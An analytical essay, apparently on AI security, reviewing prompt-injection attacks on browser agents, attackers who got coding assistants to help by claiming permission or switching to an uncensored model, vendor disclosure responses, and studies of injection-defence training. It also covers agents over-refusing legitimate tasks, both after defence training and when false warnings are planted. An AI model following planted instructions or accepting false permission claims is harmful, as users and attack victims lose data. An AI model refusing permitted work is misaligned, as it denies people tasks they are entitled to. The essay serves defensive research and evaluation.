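LayerX goes further and concludes that the agents broke their safety guardrails, by which it means their training. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, *BioShocking Exploit Exposes Major Security Flaws in AI Browsers* (2026), attributes the incident to a bypass of both "built-in safety controls" and "fundamental web security protocols". The published results don't establish that any trained refusal failed. LayerX says a model should refuse to leak credentials, but it doesn't report asking these six agents to leak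 any.

The wording of that plain request would matter, as it did in the dispute over Fable 5. A programmer might reasonably tell a browser agent to copy a password from their own repository into a form. The same programmer would have no good reason to say that the form belongs to a thief. Testers should make both requests in the same browser, with the same file and the same destination:

- If an agent refuses both requests but copies the file during the game, the page has probably got it past a refusal.
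- If it carries out the first and refuses the second, it may simply have failed to notice who would receive the password.
- If it carries out both, there was no refusal to bypass.

LayerX also gives no success rates, so an agent that failed once looks the same as one that failed every time. The results may be out of date too, because LayerX sent its reports to five of the companies in October 2025 and to Anthropic in January 2026, months before the coverage in June.

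LayerX recommends that a browser ask the user before it copies anything from a logged-in account. This would help however the agents had been trained, because the user might notice that a game was asking for a password.

### Attackers who said they had permission

The hackers Cisco Talos studied didn't need to inject anything. Talos collected prompt logs and other files from computers running tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers had exposed these files by accident and mostly used closed models.

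Talos concluded that guardrails gave little protection. Most of the time, a user said they were allowed to do something and the model went ahead. Talos found no sophisticated disguises in the prompts.

These users were directing their own tools, so no outsider was giving the orders. It is harder to tell whether the models would have refused a plain request, because permission is part of what makes the request acceptable. Testing a company's website for weaknesses is a normal job with the company's consent but may be a crime without it. A false claim of permission can therefore lead a model to apply the right rule to the wrong facts, as invented research may have done in the thalidomide conversations.

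Some claims were apparently true. One user's files listed the systems they were authorised to test under a private bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding security flaws. The model helped produce more than 40 findings. Talos thought this user was a legitimate researcher, in which case no safeguard failed.

A few of the logs come close to a before-and-after comparison. In one, an operator planning a huge email campaign asked an AI whether it was legal. The AI objected that the recipients hadn't signed up and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". The operator then claimed that the recipients were former users of the operator's own site, and the AI withdrew its objection, even though the names of the mailing lists pointed to other companies. The claim evidently changed the AI's judgement, but the AI was giving an opinion on the plan, so this isn't quite a refusal that turned into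 compliance.

Another user met resistance when asking the model to build working attacks, but at times only had to repeat that the work was for a bug bounty to get it to comply. Talos doesn't say how often this worked. Repeating the request without that claim might have worked too, since models sometimes answer a request they have just refused.

Other refusals held, or came too late:

- A Brazilian Portuguese speaker's AI refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation, and declined to make a form for stealing logins. In other conversations it accepted short claims of ownership and helped with password attacks. One of these tried about 1.9 million passwords without success.
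- Someone building a tool to flood websites with traffic seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs. The model objected repeatedly, but only after it had built the basic tool.
- A Spanish speaker's model pushed back on a request to look for weaknesses in an app. The user switched to an uncensored model, which did the work. In at least one case, the user's agent copied a database with more than 1,300 users.

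Talos counts the attacker's switch to another model as evidence that guardrails accomplish little. That is fair from the victims' point of view, but the first model's safety training worked. The attacker avoided it by using a different model, so the switch doesn't show how easily that training could have been bypassed.

Talos gives no overall compliance rate, and people who carelessly exposed their files may not be typical attackers. To test whether claiming permission affects compliance, testers could give one model the same tasks many times with no claim, with an unsupported claim, and with verifiable proof. If the model refused the tasks without a claim but accepted them with an unsupported one, the claim would be responsible.

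When a model complies with a request because of a user's unproven claim, whether that counts as a jailbreak depends on the developer's policy. If the policy requires the model to demand proof, the claim bypassed its training. If the policy is to accept users' claims without proof, the training worked as intended and the policy is at fault.

Some models in the logs did respond with requests for a link to a bug bounty programme or a written agreement. A model alone may be unable to confirm that such a document is real, so an external safeguard is needed, such as an account system that verifies security professionals. Refusing more often isn't an easy substitute, because it can also delay legitimate work. *The story behind the intelligence*, another 2026 post from Cisco Talos, describes a July breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's main cloud model refused to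 analyse forensic data, which delayed the company's response.

### What companies do with the reports

Companies also have to decide which of these failures count as security flaws. According to Adversa AI, Google's vulnerability disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks, so Adversa didn't send Google the Gemini results. SecurityWeek wrote that the researchers "could not" disclose them, which is too strong, since the researchers could still have contacted Google outside the programme.

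Google seems to treat unauthorised actions differently. infosecge's *indirect prompt injection live fire 2026* (2026), a post on a little-known security site, describes a flaw in Antigravity, Google's coding agent, that let an attacker run code despite the product's secure mode. The security company Pillar reported the flaw on 7 January. According to the post, Google accepted the report that month, fixed the flaw in February and paid a reward in March.

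Here is how companies responded to reports of data loss or unauthorised actions:

| Company | What the product did | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Antigravity ran an attacker's code | Fixed, with a reward |
| OpenAI | Atlas handed over credentials | Fixed |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT leaked chats despite Lockdown Mode | Patched |
| Anthropic | The Chrome plugin handed over credentials | Tried to fix it, but LayerX says the patch failed |
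| Perplexity | Comet handed over credentials | Closed the report without acting |
| xAI | Grok sent out chat histories | Acknowledged the report in June, but the attack still worked on 19 August |

The Google cases fit a rule that separates forbidden content from unauthorised actions. The OpenAI and Anthropic cases all involve lost data, so they can't show whether either company would handle a report of forbidden content differently.

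A vendor won't necessarily fix a flaw just because it leaks data. Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, a 2024 post on a security blog, describes an earlier way to make Grok leak a user's chat messages and IP address. Three volunteers confirmed that it worked. xAI closed the report, saying the flaw had no practical impact. The blog's author replied that leaking such data is clearly a vulnerability and that only its severity was debatable.

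Neither Adversa nor The Register gives Google's reason for excluding jailbreaks. One practical reason may be that engineers can often trace a data leak to a particular missing check, add the check and confirm that the leak has stopped. But refusals are probabilistic, and a model may occasionally answer a forbidden request even without an attack, so a developer can't tell from one such answer what to fix.

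Excluding jailbreaks from security programmes can leave gaps in filters unreported, though. Adversa's technique hid text from the filters of both chatbots. On Grok, by Adversa's account, this helped an attacker steal data, the kind of harm that security programmes exist to prevent. On Gemini it produced forbidden text, which counted as a jailbreak, so Adversa didn't report it to Google. If Google later gives Gemini's code tool access to outside websites, the same gap in the filter could help someone steal data there too.

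## Does training against one kind of attack protect against the other?

Training a model to resist only jailbreaks or only injections, then testing it on both, gives some evidence about why these attacks work. If training against injections makes them fail but leaves jailbreaks as effective as before, the two attacks must depend at least partly on different mechanisms. If both become less effective, they may share a mechanism.

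The same results can have other causes, though. If an attack almost never worked before the training, its success rate could hardly fall, so an unchanged rate is weak evidence that the training didn't protect against it. Both attacks may also fail more often because the training data included both, or because the model now refuses nearly every request. The most useful test therefore uses a model that was trained against only one of the attacks and still does its ordinary work.

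### What each kind of training teaches

Refusal training teaches a model to judge what a request asks for, while instruction-hierarchy training teaches it to judge who gave an instruction. SecAlign, a 2024 defence against injection, relies on preference training instead. Each example has an input with a planted instruction and two possible answers, and the training makes one answer more likely and the other less likely. Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, write the loss for one example as

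$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one. The model in training gives an answer with probability $\pi$, and an unchanged copy gives the same answer with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$, which is 0.1 here, scales the comparison. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63.

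The formula doesn't refer to injections or authority, so the choice of answers determines what the model learns. In an example from Li and Zhao, a user asks for the contents of a file that includes a planted command. In the rejected answer, the model carries out the command. In the preferred answer, it says that it can't follow instructions from files, but it doesn't list the contents. A model trained on many such pairs could start refusing whenever a file looks suspicious.

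*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why a defence against injection shouldn't simply make the model refuse. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, so refusing is often right. In an indirect injection the user's task is legitimate, so the model should ignore the planted instruction and finish the task.

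Suppose each kind of training worked perfectly. Refusal training would stop a customer's email from getting weapon-making instructions into a manager's summary, but the email could still get the model to change a date. Instruction-hierarchy training would block both requests because neither came from the manager, but it wouldn't help if the manager asked for the weapon-making instructions. Perfect protection against injections would therefore also prevent safety bypasses that arrive in outside content, without making the model's refusals stronger. Jailbreaks that imitate the model's own reasoning may be an exception, because if they work through role confusion, a model that recognises roles better should resist them too.

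### Separate scores in system cards

System cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, usually cover the two kinds of attack separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 99.99% of users' attempts to override higher-ranking instructions. The second result had little room to improve because Sol had failed on only about 0.05% of direct attacks, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

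OpenAI also found Astra more robust to jailbreaks than Sol. One test used a fixed set of prompts about biological, violent and cybersecurity risks, and another used attackers that adapted over several messages. The company ran these tests without the classifiers that protect its products, so the results are evidence about the models themselves.

OpenAI trained Astra against both attacks, so its improvement on both doesn't show that training against one protects against the other. The scores also measure different things. The indirect injection figure is an average over attempts, while a model passes the multi-message jailbreak test only if it avoids unsafe help in every one of a set number of attempts. If each attempt had a 0.21% chance of success, the average would look excellent, but an attacker would have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

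Anthropic's results for the two kinds of attack diverge more. Claude Sonnet 5 resisted injections better than Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic found that the two models handled harmful requests comparably overall. In coding tests related to cybersecurity, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably but also refused more legitimate ones. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside testing company. In September, Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.1, gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. That last result seems to reflect how the model handles plain harmful requests more than how well it resists jailbreaks.

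Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, also covers harmlessness and prompt injection under separate headings for Anthropic's newest models. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, and Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. If a jailbreak worked on Mythos but not on the Fable product, the likely reason would be the safeguards rather than the training.

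Google's model card for the older Gemini 3 reports improvements over previous models rather than absolute attack success rates, according to VentureBeat. Readers therefore can't compare its results with OpenAI's percentages.

We therefore can't use these results to rank the three companies on either kind of attack, or to tell whether the two rankings would agree. Comparisons within a company are fairer. Astra beat Sol on both attacks, while Sonnet 5 improved most clearly on injections. Sonnet 5's gain suggests that a model can get better at resisting injections without improving similarly at handling harmful requests, although Anthropic may have changed several parts of the training at once.

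### What injection training does to refusals

Li and Zhao come closer to testing whether protection carries over. They compared small open models with versions further trained against injections. Besides SecAlign, they tested StruQ and Meta SecAlign. StruQ trains a model to separate instructions from data using special markers. Meta SecAlign, Meta's official version of SecAlign, adds a role for untrusted text.

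They sent each model harmful requests, including disguised and encoded ones, and harmless technical text containing words that are common in attacks. The table shows how often the models refused:

| Training and model | Attacks, before | Attacks, after | Harmless text, before | Harmless text, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ, Llama 3 8B | 82.7% | 37.4% | 0.0% | 70.5% |
| SecAlign, Llama 3 8B | 82.7% | 26.7% | 0.0% | 24.6% |
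| Meta SecAlign, Llama 3.1 8B | 79.6% | 68.0% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| StruQ, Mistral 7B | 12.8% | 18.0% | 0.0% | 54.5% |
| SecAlign, Mistral 7B | 12.8% | 6.6% | 0.0% | 36.1% |

After injection training, Llama 3 refused far fewer of the 289 attacks in this set, which the researchers built to show failures. They chose 160 of the attacks because an undefended model refused and a defended one complied, and the other 129 because they got past several defences. The large drops in refusals are therefore weak evidence of how often refusals would fail on a typical set of harmful requests.

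The Meta SecAlign result is more useful. It appears to come from a broader set of 500 attacks and 500 harmless prompts, since a refusal rate of 0.2% is impossible with the 61 harmless prompts in the smaller set. Refusals of attacks fell by 11.6 percentage points, and refusals of harmless text did not increase. In this test, training against injections did not add protection against harmful requests in the user's message and may have weakened the model's existing protection.

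Mistral refused so few attacks to begin with that its small changes are hard to interpret. There is also less evidence on whether strengthening refusals protects against injections. HARC strengthened refusals, but its developers didn't test it against injections.

### Where the 78% comes from

In their position paper, Li and Zhao use these experiments to argue that safety training can make a model less safe. Their main example is an agent that retrieves content containing a request to delete a user's account. They write that the undefended model refuses, while the defended model carries out the deletion 78% of the time across such attacks.

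The original experiment doesn't support that description. The account deletion is a single example in *The Autonomy Tax*, and the request goes directly to the model rather than through retrieved content. The StruQ version of Llama 3 carried out 78% of an entire category of disguised requests, whatever they asked for, while the undefended version carried out 22%.

The 78% figure is doubtful even as a rate for that category. StruQ's rates for the three categories were 78%, 86% and 68%, but its overall rate was 62.6%. An overall rate can't be lower than all three if every attack belongs to one of the categories. The example is also closer to a jailbreak than an injection, because the attacker disguises a request that the undefended model refuses.

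Li and Zhao also use Meta SecAlign's 68.0% to claim that a defence with an untrusted role did worse than no defence, but in that run they put the attacks in the user's role. When they put the same attacks in the untrusted role, the model refused 79.6% of them, the same as the undefended version. Even the second run isn't a clean test of injection resistance, because the user's message asked the model to process whatever was in the untrusted role.

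Li and Zhao then used the untrusted role for tool results in 97 AgentDojo tasks, and Meta SecAlign completed 89.7% of them. They fault the defence because the model never warned about the attack-like phrases in those results. But the defence is meant to make the agent ignore such phrases and finish the task. To judge the defence, they would need to report whether the agent followed any of the phrases.

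### Learning to recognise suspicious text

There is better evidence that some injection training teaches models to react to how text looks. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, put two harmless questions in one prompt. Injections often come at the end of an input, so a model might learn to distrust whatever comes last. These are the refusal rates for questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark:

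| Model | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no defence | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3, StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3, SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, no defence | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral, StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

When a prompt contained two questions, Llama 3 answered the second correctly 5% of the time with StruQ, compared with 62% without it. The model had evidently learned to reject a second task because of its position. That rule would stop many injections, but it also stops a user from getting answers to two questions at once.

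The evidence about trigger words is weaker than the study's abstract suggests. Li and colleagues report that a single word common in attacks can raise false refusals by up to 50%. This figure comes from LakeraGuard, an external filter, although Li and Zhao repeat it as a result of training. LakeraGuard rejected 9.1% of ordinary safe prompts and 58.5% of a separate set of 113 harmless prompts with trigger words. It still rejected 47.7% of the second set after the researchers removed those words, so the words account for only about 11 percentage points of the difference.

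The trained models changed much less. On the prompts with trigger words, their refusal rates ranged from 2.7 points below the undefended model's rate to 12.4 points above it. Li and colleagues also attribute a drop in accuracy on reasoning tests, averaging up to 18.8 points, to unfamiliar topics. They didn't compare familiar and unfamiliar topics directly, so the training may have reduced accuracy for another reason.

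Agents can fail before they read any outside text. On AgentDojo, Li and Zhao found that the SecAlign version of Llama 3 refused to take a first step in 47.4% of tasks, and the StruQ version refused or produced an invalid action in 77.3%. The undefended model failed at that point in 3.1%. We would expect roughly this if SecAlign's preferred answers often decline the task, as in the file example.

The StruQ version of Llama 3 must often have recovered from a bad first step, because it still completed 80.4% of tasks, compared with 86.6% without the defence. With SecAlign, timeouts rose from 13.4% to 36.1% on Llama 3 and from 49.5% to 99.0% on Mistral. Li and Zhao write that defence training raised timeouts from 13% to as high as 99%, but the first figure is from Llama 3 and the second is from Mistral.

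Meta SecAlign had neither problem. It took a valid first step in 94.8% of tasks and completed 85.6%, so training against injections doesn't have to cause this kind of damage. But Meta SecAlign seems sensitive to what an attack looks like, since the version in NTBench followed few fixed targets but many that were close to the correct answer.

### Training a model to check its task

RETA, a defence that He and colleagues published in June 2026, challenges Li and Zhao's claim that training can't make an agent's actions safe. RETA trains a model to reason before each tool call about whether the action follows from the user's task, which stays the same even if an attacker rewords the injection.

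The researchers used a simulated attacker to supply varied, successful injections. They then trained the defended model with three rewards: one for not completing the injected task, one for completing the user's task and one for sound reasoning about both tasks. A model that refuses everything earns the first reward but not the second.

They trained RETA on shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks, then tested it on AgentDojo's office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. The attackers could adjust to each defence. Such tests are important because, as Nasr and colleagues showed in 2025, a defence that stops fixed attacks can fail when attackers adapt to it. These are the results:

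| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, Qwen3 4B | Ordinary tasks completed, Qwen3 4B | Attacks that succeeded, Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary tasks completed, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 61.9% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| Meta SecAlign | 12.5% | 64.9% | 5.00% | 46.4% |
| RETA | 2.92% | 60.8% | 3.75% | 45.4% |

RETA cut successful attacks by about 90% on Qwen and 75% on Llama, with only a small loss on ordinary tasks. In 240 tests on each model, covering six kinds of attack on 40 cases, RETA let through 7 attacks on Qwen, compared with 30 for Meta SecAlign. On Llama it let through 9 compared with 12, a difference that could be chance. However, RETA completed only 55.8% of the user's tasks during attacks on Qwen, compared with 69.2% for Meta SecAlign.

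A version trained only on fixed attacks followed 50.0% of injections from one adaptive attacker, compared with 7.5% for the full version. Some of the reliance on surface cues may therefore come from narrow training data rather than from a limit of training itself.

Training improved the agents' actions under attack, which refutes the strongest form of the claim, but these results don't show that training is enough. In some failures, the model recognised that an instruction was untrusted but carried it out anyway. In others, it rejected information that the user's task required. A permission check outside the model could stop some failures of the first kind, regardless of what the model wrote in its reasoning.

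RETA's tests cover injections but not jailbreaks, and there is little reason to expect it to protect much against the latter. If a manager using the model asks for weapon-making instructions, writing them follows directly from the user's task, so the model would need its refusal training to turn the manager down. RETA's check could block the same request if it appeared in a customer's email.

### When a false warning stops the work

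Making a model more cautious can also give attackers something to exploit. Xiao planted false compliance warnings in material that agents read while working (*When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, November 2026). The warnings asked for nothing harmful but were meant to make an agent refuse legitimate work, so the injection succeeded by using the model's caution rather than bypassing it.

Xiao used pairs of tasks from AgentAbstain, a benchmark that tests whether agents hold back when they should not act. Of 63 pairs involving conflicting evidence or a risk that emerges during the task, 51 had a text field through which the false warning could reach the agent. The official records did not change, so the agent should have completed the task, after checking the warning if necessary.

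Each agent did the tasks once with the ordinary prompt and once with a "caution-first" prompt, which told it to stop and report any sign of risk. The rate of false stops is the share of the 51 pairs in which the agent completed the task without the warning but failed with it:

| Model | False stops, ordinary prompt | False stops, caution-first prompt | Tasks completed without a warning, ordinary prompt | Tasks completed without a warning, caution-first prompt |
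|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% | 98% | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% | 88% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% | 96% | 96% |

Gemini looked the safest against this attack until the prompt changed. With the new prompt, it stopped in 44 of the 51 pairs instead of 5. It did just as well on clean tasks, which had no warning, so a developer who tested only those wouldn't have noticed the problem. GPT-5.4's increase is less clear because the new prompt also made it worse at clean tasks.

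The caution-first prompt told the agents to stop if they found any warning, so agents that stopped were partly following their developer's instructions. The prompt is also an external safeguard, so the large increases don't show that safety training has the same effect. But false warnings stopped some work even with the ordinary prompt, so the added instructions weren't the only cause of the weakness.

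The wording of a restriction also mattered in some tests. In seven document tasks, Xiao described the same legal restriction either in explicit warning language or as plain facts. DeepSeek stopped in all seven when given the warning and in none when given the facts. GPT-5.4 and Gemini also stopped more often with the warning, but the samples were too small to rule out chance. DeepSeek showed no difference in publishing tasks, so it doesn't always depend on warning language.

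As a defence, Xiao labelled each source by how far the agent should trust it and told the agent to verify a warning before stopping. The agent could compare the warning with official records or with the content itself. The table shows how many tasks with false warnings the agents completed, using 15 document tasks and 16 publishing tasks:

| Model and task type | Ordinary prompt | Caution-first prompt | Provenance check |
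|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, documents | 80% | 27% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4, documents | 67% | 33% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, documents | 100% | 13% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, publishing | 69% | 19% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4, publishing | 50% | 31% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, publishing | 81% | 38% | 75% |

Comparing the check with the caution-first prompt overstates its benefit, because the check replaced that prompt, and removing the instruction to stop at any warning would have helped by itself. Compared with the ordinary prompt, the check helped DeepSeek by 6 to 20 percentage points and GPT-5.4 by 6 points on documents. It made no difference to Gemini on documents, and both GPT-5.4 and Gemini did worse with it on publishing tasks.

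Xiao supplied accurate labels, whereas a real product would have to work out which sources to trust. Forged labels had little effect on the document tasks, apparently because agents could still check the official records. In publishing tasks, forged labels raised Gemini's rate of stopping from 25% to 38%. When Xiao also changed the official records to show that someone had withdrawn approval, the agents correctly stopped in 93% to 100% of document tasks.

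An agent that learns to discount unverified warnings might also ignore a real one. Xiao tested this with confidential information that carried a warning from an untrusted source. In seven publishing tasks, the check reduced DeepSeek's leaks from three to two and Gemini's from four to one, but GPT-5.4's rose from two to three. With so few tasks, any of these changes could be due to chance.
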